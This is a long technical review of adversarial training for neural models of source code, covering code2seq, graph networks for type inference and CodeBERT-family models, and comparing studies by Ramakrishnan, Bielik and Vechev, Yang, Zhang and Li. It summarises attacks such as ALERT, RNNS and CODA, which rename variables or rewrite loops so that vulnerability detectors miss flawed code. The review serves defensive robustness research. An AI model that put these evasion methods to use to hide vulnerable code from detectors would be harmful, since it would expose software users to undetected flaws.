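In the abstract of the 2022 version of their paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that robust training beat dataset augmentation in every evaluation. This is slightly too strong, because the appendix of the 2020 version includes one case where augmentation wins. In that case, seq2seq is tested on Java-small against an attacker who applies five random rewrites with random words. The exception isn't very surprising, since augmentation also trains the model on random rewrites.

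In the table above, seq2seq on Java-small scores 27.8 with augmentation and 27.5 with adversarial training with random words, although Henkel concludes that both forms of adversarial training were better than augmentation. The difference of 0.3 means little, because most of the scores probably come from a single run, and another run with a different random start could easily reverse the order. Henkel mentions training "over 32 models", and two models, four datasets and four kinds of training already make 32 combinations.

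Neither exception changes the main result. With gradient-chosen words, adversarial training beats augmentation by at least 4 points in seven of the table's eight comparisons and by 3 points in the other, code2seq on CodeSearchNet Python.

### Why does code2seq gain less?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq is harder to harden because a single edit changes many of the syntax-tree paths that it takes as input. A simple calculation shows what they mean. Alon and colleagues consider the paths between all pairs of leaves in the tree. If a method has *n* leaves and an edit changes *m* of them, the share of leaves affected is *m*/*n*, but the share of paths with at least one changed end is

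$$1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)} \;\approx\; \frac{2m}{n} - \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2$$

Suppose a method has 40 leaves and the attacker renames a variable that occurs four times. This changes 10% of the leaves but 19% of the paths between them (150 of 780). Code2seq samples 200 paths, so about 38 of them would contain the new name. A small edit therefore changes almost twice as large a share of the input for a model that reads paths as for one that reads leaves one by one.

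The form of the change may matter more than the amount. In a token sequence, an inserted print statement is one continuous piece of text that seq2seq can learn to skip. Code2seq receives the statement as dozens of separate paths, each leading from it to a different part of the method, mixed in no particular order with the method's other paths. It has to learn to discount each of them.

Still, the number of changed paths doesn't predict the damage well. A print statement and dead code each add about four leaves to the tree, so they add about the same number of paths. With gradient-chosen words, the print statement lowers an ordinary code2seq model's score on Java-small by 10.2 points, and the dead code lowers it by only 2.9. This is only a partial objection to the conjecture, because these drops measure vulnerability before adversarial training, and the conjecture is about how much the training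 helps.

Other experiments also suggest that path-based models can become robust. Code2vec, which also uses syntax-tree paths, increased its resistance to renaming from 6% to almost 69%. Springer and colleagues tested a code2seq model hardened with the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. When a gradient-based attack replaced tokens, the hardened model scored 34.2 and an ordinary model scored 24.3. Hardening therefore recovered about four fifths of the 12 points that the ordinary model had lost. However, both attacks are narrower than a choice among eight rewrites, and code2vec was trained on about a hundred times as many methods. Perhaps code2seq learns to ignore misleading names fairly easily but has more trouble with inserted code.

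Differences in how often the attacks were refreshed can explain little of the gap between seq2seq and code2seq. The software refreshed code2seq's gradient-chosen words only half as often, so it trained on older attacks. But the gap is just as clear with random words, which don't go out of date as the weights change. With random words, seq2seq gains 10.5 points on average and code2seq gains 3.0.

Another possibility is that code2seq already gets some of the benefit of augmentation from ordinary training. It draws a new random sample of paths from each method at every training step, which Alon and colleagues found works better than a fixed sample. The network therefore never depends on seeing the whole method in one form. That might be why adding a randomly transformed copy doesn't help, though it wouldn't explain why the model remains so vulnerable to a rewrite chosen to fool it.

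No published experiment seems to test the conjecture directly. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) compares how well code2vec, code2seq and a GGNN cope with six semantics-preserving transformations, but it doesn't measure how much adversarial training helps each model. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (2022) found that transformers that take syntax trees as input are only marginally more robust than those that take token sequences. This suggests that access to the tree doesn't provide much protection by itself, but it is weak evidence about code2seq, which has a different architecture and breaks the tree up into paths. In the 2022 thesis, Henkel still describes the gap as surprising.

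One could test this conjecture directly on the existing code2seq models by sorting the test methods by the share of paths that the attack changes, then comparing the robust scores before and after adversarial training. If the conjecture is right, the gain should shrink as that share grows, and shrink faster than seq2seq's gain on the same methods. A better test would vary the number of paths that an edit affects while keeping the inserted words the same, which would separate the effect of the paths from that of the words.

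## How much do graph networks gain, and what has to be added?

In Bielik and Vechev's type-inference study, which supplies most of the evidence, adversarial training alone improved the robustness of graph networks by between zero and six points. Their best graph network gained a further nine points when they also removed the parts of the program graph that a prediction doesn't need and trained several networks in sequence. Their highest score, 99.98%, comes from networks that make no prediction at about 70% of positions.

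### Five networks for type inference

The study uses 3,000 JavaScript and TypeScript programs from popular GitHub projects, split equally between training, validation and testing. The TypeScript compiler supplies the correct types. A network chooses among nine labels: string, number, boolean, void, four function labels (one for each of those return types), and "other".

A position in a program, such as a variable or an expression, counts as robust only if the network survives every modification the attack tries:

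$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if some tried modification gives a wrong type} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *N* is the number of positions. The attack tries 20 modifications per sample in each epoch of training and 1,300 in testing. Some of the networks may abstain (give no answer), and an abstention counts as safe. For a network that always answers, this measure is the robust score.

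Three of the five architectures are graph networks: the GGNN, a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph transformer (GNT). The GCN is simpler than the GGNN, and each of its nodes roughly averages its neighbours' vectors. In the GNT, each node learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The other two architectures, an LSTM and DeepTyper, are recurrent. DeepTyper has an extra layer meant to keep its predictions for the same variable consistent.

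The table gives the median and standard deviation of robustness, in percent, over three training runs with different random starts. The standard deviations come from the code and results that the researchers published on GitHub as *robust-code*, under their laboratory's account, eth-sri.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 49.1 ± 1.1 | 49.3 ± 3.1 | 0.2 |
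| GNT | 47.4 ± 1.0 | 50.0 ± 0.5 | 2.6 |
| GGNN | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 57.9 ± 1.5 | 5.8 |
| LSTM | 44.9 ± 1.3 | 51.9 ± 1.3 | 7.0 |
| DeepTyper | 52.4 ± 1.2 | 55.1 ± 2.6 | 2.7 |

The gains of the GGNN and the LSTM are several times larger than the spread between runs, so they are very likely real. The GNT's gain is probably real too. DeepTyper's gain is about the size of the spread and could disappear with a few more runs. The GCN showed no measurable gain.

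The GGNN's gain also shows in the attack success rate, which fell from about 40% to about 33%.

Bielik's (2020) talk slides, *Robust Models for Source Code*, show robustness rising from 45% to 57% with adversarial training. The 45% appears to be the LSTM's score before that training, and the 57% the GGNN's score after it. No single network in the table gained more than seven points.

### Does every prediction depend on too much of the program?

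Bielik and Vechev argue that adversarial training can't do much by itself because existing networks base each prediction on the whole program. In a file of hundreds of lines, one edit anywhere can then disturb all the predicted types at once. The network would have to learn to ignore a huge number of irrelevant edits separately for each position.

The LSTM gained more than any of the graph networks, which is evidence against this being the main obstacle. If it were, the recurrent networks should have gained least, because an LSTM can carry information from any part of the program to any other, while in a graph network an edit that is far enough away can't reach the predicted node. However, the LSTM started from the lowest score and ended up only about where the GGNN began, so perhaps it just had more easy mistakes to correct. DeepTyper is stronger evidence against the explanation, because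 it also reads the whole program, yet with ordinary training it was as robust as the GGNN and more robust than the other two graph networks.

An earlier version of the paper gave the explanation much stronger support. In that version, an ordinary LSTM was robust at 4.2% of positions and a graph transformer at 54.9%. Adversarial training changed these figures to 5.4% and 54.3%. Testing in the final version uses 1,300 modifications instead of 230, which should lower the scores, but the LSTM's score is ten times higher, so something else about the test must have changed. In the eth-sri logs, the LSTM run that scored 4.2% covers 121,153 positions and a run of the final GGNN covers 25,120, so the two versions may not score the same positions. The earlier conclusion that adversarial training alone is ineffective fits the earlier figures well but is too strong for the later ones.

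### Was the training attack too weak?

The small gains could also have a more mundane cause, which is that the attack used in training picks its modifications at random. Suppose that one in 500 of the possible modifications makes the network predict a wrong type at some position. The chance of finding at least one of these in *n* independent draws is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

The chance of drawing at least one damaging modification is 4% for 20 draws and 93% for 1,300. The position would therefore nearly always fail the test, but a given epoch of training would rarely include an example of the problem. Making new draws in each epoch helps somewhat, but over 20 epochs (400 draws) the network would train on a damaging modification of this kind only 0.8 times on average, which is probably too few to learn from.

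The number of useful draws may be even smaller. For each draw, the search picks a value *t* from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.4, then modifies each position with probability *t*. About 40% of these values are negative, in which case presumably nothing changes.

Bielik and Vechev describe a gradient-guided search for attacks but don't use it in their experiments. Training the same five networks against attacks found this way would be a good test of the two explanations. If the GCN and the GNT still gained little, the case for whole-program dependence would be much stronger.

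More training data doesn't seem to improve robustness much. In the earlier version of the paper, a training set ten times as large raised the adversarially trained graph transformer's accuracy from 90.3% to 93.4%, but its robustness rose only from about 54% to 57%.

### Removing edges from the graph

To fix this, Bielik and Vechev give the network less of the program. In their example with the colour code, the function passes part of the string `hex` to `parseInt`, which converts text to a number. The result is a number whatever the arguments are called, so the network needs only `parseInt(_, _)` to make its prediction. Renaming `hex` to `color` can't change this prediction, because the network no longer receives the name.

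The method learns which parts to keep:

1. Train the network and score each node's importance for a prediction. The score is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's embedding, scaled so that all the scores add up to 1.
2. Find a small set of edge kinds that still connects every important node to the node whose type the network predicts.
3. Remove all other edges and train the network adversarially on the smaller graphs.
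4. Repeat until no further edges can go.

The method groups edges only by their type and the syntactic types of the two nodes they join, for example an identifier and a function call. It keeps or removes all edges in a group together. This rule ignores names and constants, so renaming a variable can't bring a removed edge back. A more selective rule could look at the rest of the program, but then an attacker could influence it by editing a distant line.

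Step 2 is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables. It treats importance as something that has to flow along the edges to the predicted node. Each kind of edge *q* has a capacity *c*_q, and the solver minimises the total capacity:

$$\min \sum_q c_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f_{st} \le c_{q(s,t)} \quad \text{and} \quad r_v + \sum_s f_{sv} = \sum_t f_{vt}$$

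Here *f*_st is the flow from node *s* to node *t*. For an important node, *r*_v is its importance as a whole-number percentage. For the predicted node, *r*_v is the negative of the sum of all the other values, and for every remaining node it is 0. The last constraint requires all flow that starts at or enters a node to leave it, except at the predicted node, which absorbs the flow.

Bielik and Vechev illustrate this with a small graph in which the network predicts the type of node 1. Node 1 has importance 0.3 and node 6 has importance 0.7. Node 1 needs no path to itself, so *r*₆ = 70 and *r*₁ = −70. The letters in the table stand for syntactic types.

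| Edge | Kind | Flow | Capacity of this kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 3 | D to B | 70 | 70 | kept |
| 3 → 1 | B to A | 70 | 70 | kept |
| 5 → 2 | B to A | 0 | 70 | kept |
| 1 → 3 | A to B | 0 | 0 | removed |
| 1 → 2 | A to A | 0 | 0 | removed |

The importance of node 6 flows through node 3 to node 1, and this requires 70 units of capacity on each of two kinds of edge. The edge from node 5 to node 2 carries no flow, but it stays because it is the same kind as the edge from node 3 to node 1. Keeping it is harmless here because no edge leads from node 2 to node 1 any more, so an attacker can change anything under node 2 without affecting the prediction.

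The actual optimization problem covers all the training programs at once. The solver counts each kind of edge only once, however many programs use it, so it tends to select kinds that many predictions share. The method assumes that keeping the important nodes connected will roughly preserve accuracy, because the network's loss isn't part of the optimization. It then retrains the network on what is left.

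For some predictions, so little of the graph remains that one could test every name in the vocabulary and prove that no renaming changes the answer. Adversarial training alone can't guarantee this.

Smaller graphs also make the random attack stronger, because it doesn't waste draws on positions that can't affect the prediction. Bielik lists this among the advantages and notes that pruning could be combined with a gradient-based search. Pruning would therefore help whether the problem was whole-program dependence or a weak attack, so we can't infer from its success why adversarial training did so little on the full graphs.

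### Why abstaining makes robustness easy

Few edges could go if the network had to stay accurate on every position, since hard cases may need a lot of context. Bielik and Vechev therefore add "abstain" as a tenth label and change the loss to

$$-\log\,(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}})$$

where *p*_y is the probability of the correct type and *o* is a weight. Putting some probability on a type pays off when its chance of being correct is greater than 1/*o*. Training starts with *o* = 9, the number of types, so almost any reasonable guess is worthwhile. It then lowers *o* towards 1, where only a certain answer is.

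At *o* = 1, a network that always abstains has *p*_abstain = 1, so its loss on every program is −log 1 = 0, the lowest possible. Such a network is useless because it never predicts a type, yet it is 100% robust, since no modification can make it predict a wrong one.

An earlier experiment shows that this is a practical problem. Bielik and Vechev trained the graph transformer to answer only when it was sure, and added the parts of their method in stages:

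| Method | Positions answered correctly on unmodified code | Share of these that stayed correct under every modification | Correct and stable, as a share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention only | 2.5% | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| With adversarial training | 2.0% | 28.9% | 0.6% |
| With pruning and several networks as well | 24.1% | 95.9% | 23.1% |

All three versions have a robustness above 99.7%, but two of them rarely make a prediction. The last column measures their usefulness much better, and there the full method is about 40 times better than abstention with adversarial training.

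A network can also score well by always giving the same answer. In the training log that eth-sri shows for the LSTM, 62% of the positions have the type "other". If the test programs are similar, a network that always predicted "other" would have about 62% accuracy and robustness. That robustness is higher than any of the five networks reached through adversarial training alone.

### Several networks in a row

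Bielik and Vechev use a sequence of networks, each of which makes a prediction only when its confidence is high and leaves most positions to the next. They add each network's predictions to the program graphs for the next network to use. For example, once one network has predicted that `parseInt(...)` returns a number, the next can predict that `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` is also a number without using anything inside the call. Each network also has its own pruned graph. In the earlier version of the paper, with a target accuracy of 99%, one network made predictions for 18% of positions, and a sequence of twelve did so for 39%.

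In the final version, the GNT sequence that stops when no network is confident enough has a robustness of 99.98%, but it abstains at about 70% of positions. Its score therefore isn't comparable with those of networks that always answer. If abstentions counted as failures, the sequence could score no more than about 30%, well below the ordinary GNT's 47.4%. A tool that suggests types could still use it and leave the uncertain ones to the programmer, who may find wrong suggestions more annoying than missing ones.

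The more informative result comes from a sequence of GGNNs in which the last network must make a prediction for every remaining position. The sequence reaches 67.0% robustness and 87.7% accuracy on unmodified code. Its robustness is nine points higher than that of the GGNN with adversarial training alone and 15 points higher than that of the ordinary GGNN. Without an attack, it gets 22,033 of 25,120 test positions right. The attack makes 5,214 of these predictions wrong, or 24%, compared with about 33% after adversarial training alone.

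These results combine pruning with a sequence of networks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. I suspect pruning matters more. In the earlier version, a single network with pruning answered 18% of positions, compared with 2% for the network without it, though the 2% figure is for a stricter accuracy target. A sequence of networks trained adversarially on the full graphs would be a fairer comparison.

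### Later work on graph networks

There has been little follow-up work on graph networks. Yefet and colleagues attacked a GGNN and GNN-FiLM, but their adversarial training results are for code2vec. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a graph network for code on the min-max objective while repeating the search for worst-case transformations as the weights change.

The closest study, *NatGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025), attacks networks that detect vulnerabilities in C code. The attack changes the structure of a function in ways that look ordinary, without renaming anything. For example, it turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or negates the condition of an `if` statement and swaps its branches. When every permitted rewrite and combination is available, the attack makes three graph networks miss between 33% and 53% of the vulnerable functions they had correctly flagged.

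Retraining one of these networks, ReGVD, with rewritten functions added to its training set cut the share of vulnerable functions that could evade it from 47.5% to 7.5%. This looks much better than any result in the type-inference study, but the test set had only 40 functions (evasions fell from 19 to 3), and the training and test rewrites followed the same rules.

The retraining did not search for the worst version either, so by the definitions used here it is closer to augmentation than to adversarial training. Rath and colleagues generated 24,835 rewritten copies of 360 vulnerable functions and added them to the training set in increasing amounts. The best result came from adding 85% of the copies, which almost doubled the training set from 21,854 functions to 42,963.

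Another problem is that all the added functions are vulnerable, which raises the vulnerable share of the training set from just under half to over 70%. A network trained on that mixture may flag more code as vulnerable whether or not it is. A network that flagged everything would have an evasion rate of zero, just as a type-inference network that always abstains is perfectly robust. Rath and colleagues report only the evasion rate for the retrained network, so one can't tell how many false positives it produces. They report both measures for another defence, a majority vote of three graph networks, which cut evasion to 16.9% but produced 56% more false positives than ReGVD alone.

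They also object that a skilled attacker would concentrate on the parts of the program that remain after pruning. They didn't attack a pruned network, but the point seems right to me. Pruning protects a prediction from irrelevant edits but not from a rewrite of the condition that makes a function vulnerable. It may also remove less in vulnerability detection than in type inference, because a vulnerability can depend on several lines that are far apart.

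Some failures happen while the graph is being built, before the network runs. *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examines a detector for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The software that builds its graphs recognises state variables by a list of 47 names. If a contract uses any other name, the graph loses the information needed to find the vulnerability. Adversarial training can't fix this, because the network never receives that information.

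One reason for the lack of new work may be that interest has shifted to language models. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that graph-based detectors are less accurate than those based on language models but need much less computation. Han and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for large code models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. Running the full search in every epoch would take much less computation with a small graph network.

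## Does adversarial training work for CodeBERT and later pre-trained models?

Adversarial training makes CodeBERT and its successors harder to fool, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Some papers report that hardened models correctly classify about 90% of the adversarial programs that fooled the original models. Fewer papers run new attacks on their hardened models, and those report that the attack success rate falls by about 8 to 67 percentage points. Nearly all of these papers use one-off adversarial fine-tuning. The main exception is SPACE, which searches for new perturbations in every batch but applies them to embeddings instead of rewriting programs.

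GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 also appear throughout this work. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture as CodeBERT but also receives the program's data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. CodeT5 adds a decoder, so it can generate text as well as classify code.

### Subwords, queries and fine-tuning

Code2vec has one vocabulary entry for each whole name, while CodeBERT splits names into pieces using byte-pair encoding, which keeps common character sequences whole and breaks up the rest. In an example from Yang and colleagues, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. CodeBERT can therefore process any name, so an attacker isn't limited to a fixed list of names.

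Renaming a variable can also change the length of the input. If a variable occurs 20 times and the attacker replaces its one-token name with a five-token name, the input grows by 80 tokens and most of the later tokens move to new positions. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so the last lines of a long function may be cut off. Some attacks with long names may therefore succeed more because of the added length than because of what the name means.

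Most attacks on these models use only the model's outputs, which takes many queries. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that ALERT needs about 1,080 predictions per function on average when it attacks a CodeBERT vulnerability detector. By comparison, DAMP tests at most six names per method on code2vec.

That number largely explains why one-off fine-tuning is so common. The detector's training set has 21,854 functions, so attacking each one once would take about 24 million predictions. If a training pass takes as long as three predictions, that is as much computation as 360 epochs of ordinary training, and fine-tuning a detector like this normally takes about five. Most research groups would not have the computing power to repeat the attack in every epoch.

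Using only the model's outputs makes sense for testing a realistic attack, but much less sense for training, because a developer hardening their own model knows its weights and can use gradients.

Developers usually add robustness during fine-tuning because pre-training takes far more computation. (CLAWSAT, which also uses adversarial programs in pre-training, is an exception.)

### ALERT: testing on old attacks

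Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for three tasks: vulnerability detection in C, clone detection in Java, and authorship attribution (identifying which of 66 programmers wrote a Python file). They then used ALERT to attack each of the six resulting models on its own training set.

They skipped programs that the model already got wrong or that had no local variable to rename. For every other program, they kept the first rewritten version that the model got wrong or, if there was none, the one that most reduced its confidence in the correct answer. They then did one-off adversarial fine-tuning on the original training set combined with these rewritten programs.

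| Model and task | ALERT's success rate before hardening | Old adversarial programs classified correctly after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 53.62% | 88.11% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 27.79% | 87.31% |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 35.78% | 87.36% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 76.95% | 89.04% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 7.96% | 91.70% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 61.47% | 96.21% |

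For the last column, Yang and colleagues saved the test programs that had fooled the original models and tested the hardened models on them. The original models score 0% on these programs by construction, so a score of 88% means that most of the old attacks no longer work. It doesn't show how often a new attack would fail. In the toy example, this is like checking that the network can now handle `maxSeen`, without searching for a new attack such as `result`.

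The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of retraining alone. ALERT picks names that fool one network, so a second CodeBERT, fine-tuned on ordinary data with a different random seed, would probably also classify many of the saved programs correctly. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the 88% comes from the adversarial examples.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that a fresh MHM attack on the hardened vulnerability detector could still overturn 92% of the detector's correct predictions.

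### CARROT and CODA: fewer adversarial programs

CARROT (2022), by MHM's lead author Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues, renames identifiers and inserts dead code. It uses the model's gradients and predictions to guide a hill-climbing search, which keeps a change if it improves the attack.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* compares CARROT and ALERT with CODA on five tasks and three models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5). CODA makes a program look more like training programs with the label that the model considers second most likely for it. In one example, CodeBERT correctly classifies a C function as a sorting routine with 96.52% confidence. CODA turns its `for` loops into `while` loops and renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, names from a function that checks for palindromes. CodeBERT then classifies the function as a palindrome check with 90.88%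 confidence.

For the hardening experiment, the researchers split each test set in half. They attacked the original model on the first half, added the resulting adversarial programs to the training set, and fine-tuned the model once more. They then tested it on saved adversarial programs from the second half. Again, they fine-tuned on adversarial programs only once and did not run a new attack on the fine-tuned model.

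The table shows the results for CodeBERT. The first figure in each cell is the attack's success rate before hardening. The second is the share of saved adversarial programs that the hardened model classifies correctly when the training and test examples come from the same attack.

| Task | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 33.7% / 29.1% | 53.6% / 26.3% | 89.6% / 38.8% |
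| Clone detection | 20.8% / 83.2% | 27.8% / 72.5% | 44.7% / 89.8% |
| Authorship | 44.4% / 45.1% | 35.8% / 56.3% | 79.1% / 76.5% |
| Classifying what a program does | 44.2% / 83.5% | 10.0% / 71.8% | 56.7% / 95.4% |
| Predicting the type of defect | 71.6% / 52.7% | 65.2% / 75.9% | 95.2% / 85.4% |

Averaged across all 15 combinations of model and task, hardening corrected 56% of the saved examples for CARROT, 59% for ALERT and 74% for CODA. Accuracy on unmodified code changed by less than one point after fine-tuning with CODA, but half of the programs in that test set had appeared in rewritten form in the training data.

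The results in the ALERT column are much worse than those Yang and colleagues report for the same attack, model and tasks. For vulnerability detection, the hardened CodeBERT corrected 88% of the saved examples in their experiments but only 26% here. The gap is larger for GraphCodeBERT, which corrected 89% in their experiments and 17% here.

One likely reason is the number of adversarial programs. Yang and colleagues could add up to one for each of 21,854 training functions, while the later experiment drew on half of a test set of 2,732, so it had at most 1,366. If this is the explanation, training on a small number of adversarial examples does little for a vulnerability detector, even against unseen attacks generated by the same method. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the difference in numbers was even larger in clone detection, with up to 90,102 adversarial examples against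 2,000, yet the share of corrected examples fell only from 87% to 72%.

The authorship results in both papers are weak evidence because the test set has only 132 files. CODA's version of the experiment tests the ALERT-hardened CodeBERT on perhaps 20 saved examples, so each one changes the result by about five percentage points.

### RNNS: attacking the retrained model

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the most informative of the one-off experiments because they ran new attacks on their retrained models. Their attack, RNNS, collects real variable names from public code and represents each as a vector. It first tries 16 fixed names for every variable in the program, then starts with the variable for which the model's output varied most.

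For each variable, RNNS then tests the 60 permitted names nearest to a search point. If one of them lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, the search moves further in the direction that helped:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,\big(E(\text{current}) - E(\text{previous})\big), \qquad \text{search point} = E(\text{current}) + \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

*E* turns a name into its vector, and "current" and "previous" are the two latest names that improved the attack. RNNS can therefore estimate which names are promising without running the model on thousands of them. A new name must be within about four characters of the original's length and have a similar vector.

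The RNNS attack had a higher success rate than ALERT and MHM on all 18 combinations of model and task, sometimes by a wide margin. ALERT's 10% success rate against GraphCodeBERT in clone detection made the model look very robust, but RNNS succeeded 41% of the time. In vulnerability detection, RNNS succeeded on 89% of the functions that CodeT5 had classified correctly, compared with 69% for CodeBERT, an older model.

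The researchers then generated RNNS examples, apparently only once, for the whole training set on three tasks and retrained CodeBERT. They used contrastive training, which pulls the network's vectors for matching programs together and pushes others apart. The Java250 task is to identify which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves.

| Task | RNNS, before → after | MHM, before → after | ALERT, before → after |
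|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.2% → 40.5% | 50.5% → 23.7% | 52.3% → 24.5% |
| Authorship | 73.4% → 19.8% | 64.7% → 23.6% | 35.0% → 14.3% |
| Java250 | 75.1% → 19.7% | 74.0% → 6.7% | 50.5% → 42.9% |

These large gains show that one-off training can work for a pre-trained model. One-off fine-tuning barely helped code2vec, but it used no clean programs, so the difference may come from the training method as much as from the model. The contrastive loss may also be responsible, since Zhang and colleagues don't rule it out by testing ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

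Some of the improvement in authorship attribution probably comes from generally better training, since accuracy on unmodified files rose from 82.6% to 90.6%, and an earlier CodeBERT had reached 90.4% on this task without any adversarial examples. Java250 gives more convincing evidence for adversarial training because accuracy changed only from 96.9% to 97.6%. Multiplying accuracy by the share of correct predictions that survive the RNNS attack gives a robust score of about 24% before retraining and 78% afterwards.

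For vulnerability detection, the same calculation shows the robust score rising from 20% to 39%. The true scores are somewhat higher than these estimates, because functions without a local variable can't be attacked by renaming. But about 54% of the functions in this dataset have no vulnerability, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would score 54% under any attack. A hardened detector that scores lower than that isn't ready for use against people who want to hide vulnerable code.

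### SPACE: searching among embeddings

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) introduces SPACE, which uses gradients to find the small changes to a program's identifier embeddings that most increase the model's loss. This avoids the huge number of queries needed to search for actual names. SPACE repeats its search for every batch, as full adversarial training requires.

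Let *e*(*x*) be the matrix of embeddings for program *x*, with one row for each token, and let *δ* be a matrix of the same size. The objective is

$$\min_w \; E\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} L\big(w,\, e(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\right]$$

The Frobenius norm ‖*δ*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *δ*, so *ε* limits the total size of the change. The min-max objective is the same as in image recognition, except that the change applies to embeddings instead of pixels.

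Researchers had already used this kind of training on ordinary language, where it can perturb every token freely. SPACE, by Li and colleagues, adds two restrictions for code. It changes only identifiers, because a shifted embedding for a keyword such as `while` might stand for a different operation. It also applies the same change to every occurrence of an identifier, such as all three uses of `total` in a function, so that the occurrences still match.

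For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the perturbation of every identifier to zero.
2. Copy each identifier's perturbation to all the places where that identifier occurs, and run the network forwards and backwards.
3. Save one *K*-th of the gradient for the weights.
4. Move each perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. If its norm now exceeds *ε*, scale it back.
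5. Do steps 2 to 4 a total of *K* times, then update the weights once with the saved gradients.

Li and colleagues use *K* = 3. The perturbation starts at zero, so the first pass runs on the unmodified program, the second on a program perturbed by one step, and the third on one perturbed by two. A third of the training signal therefore comes from clean code, close to the 40% that Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose for their mixed loss. The algorithm also calculates a third step, but the network never trains on it.

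One backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, so training takes about three times as much computation as usual. For a vulnerability detector that trains for five epochs, the total is equivalent to 15 ordinary epochs. Attacking the same training set once with ALERT takes the equivalent of about 360 ordinary epochs.

### Does a perturbed embedding match a real program?

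The perturbed embeddings that SPACE produces generally don't correspond to real identifier names. Real subwords occupy separate points in the embedding space, and SPACE moves an identifier to somewhere between them without searching for the nearest real name. Li and colleagues therefore call the results "virtual" adversarial examples.

This needn't be a weakness if *ε* is large enough for the permitted region to contain the embeddings of every name an attacker might use. A network that withstood every point in the region would then withstand all those names. With a smaller region there is no such guarantee.

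SPACE seems to explore a very small region. For vulnerability detection, Li and colleagues use a step size of 0.0005, and the published algorithm divides the gradient by its length before each step. The two training steps would therefore move an identifier by at most 0.001 in total. CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 entries, so two subwords that differed by only 0.02 in each entry would be 0.55 apart, more than 500 times as far.

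With shifts this small, SPACE can only make the network slightly less sensitive to changes very close to the names in its training data. It's surprising that the shifts have any measurable effect, and the implementation may scale them differently from the published algorithm.

SPACE can't imitate some renamings at any step size. Its perturbation has one row for each piece of the original name, so it can't imitate a change from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, because the new name has many more pieces and shifts the rest of the program. It can't imitate inserted statements either. Showing that SPACE protects against real rewrites therefore requires attacking the trained model with real programs.

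### What SPACE gains over plain embedding-level training

Li and colleagues ran such attacks on GraphCodeBERT, using the vulnerability data from the ALERT experiments. This dataset is Devign, a collection of C functions, although their paper calls it Defects4J. They compared SPACE with several simpler methods. "Plain adversarial training" here means a gradient search that can perturb every token and treats each occurrence of a name separately. "Greedy" is the first and faster stage of ALERT.

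| Training | Accuracy on unmodified code | MHM success | Greedy success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 71.89% | 76.95% |
| Augmentation with rewritten programs | 63.47% | 56.24% | 69.91% | 75.91% |
| Random perturbation, all tokens | 64.41% | 54.89% | 70.69% | 74.75% |
| Plain adversarial training | 64.45% | 52.36% | 69.34% | 73.53% |
| Random perturbation, identifiers only | 65.08% | 50.27% | 65.81% | 69.54% |
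| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 61.01% | 65.89% |

SPACE has the best result in every column, and its attack success rates are about eight points lower than those of plain adversarial training. The choice of what to perturb seems to matter more than the gradient search, since random changes applied consistently to identifiers protect the model better than a gradient search over all tokens. Adding the search to the consistent version lowers attack success by another four to six points and takes almost no extra computation, because the random version also makes three passes.

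Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to their perturbations respecting the grammar of the programming language. It could also have a simpler explanation. All three attacks in the table rename identifiers, and SPACE perturbs only identifiers, while plain adversarial training also perturbs brackets and keywords, which these attacks never change.

The first row probably describes a different network from the others. Its figures for MHM and ALERT are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues published for their GraphCodeBERT, and its greedy figure differs only in the order of two digits (theirs is 71.98%). But the ordinary models in the two papers have different accuracies, 64.06% and 63.65%. The comparison between SPACE and the other trained variants is therefore more reliable than the reported drop of 11 points. Each result also comes from a single training run.

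Even with SPACE, ALERT overturns about two thirds of the detector's correct predictions. The robust score is roughly 23%, again far below the 54% that a constant answer would get. Zhang and colleagues roughly halved ALERT's success rate on the same task by retraining on real adversarial programs. They used CodeBERT, which was already less vulnerable, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no reason to think that virtual examples work better than real ones. The advantage of virtual examples is that they take much less computation.

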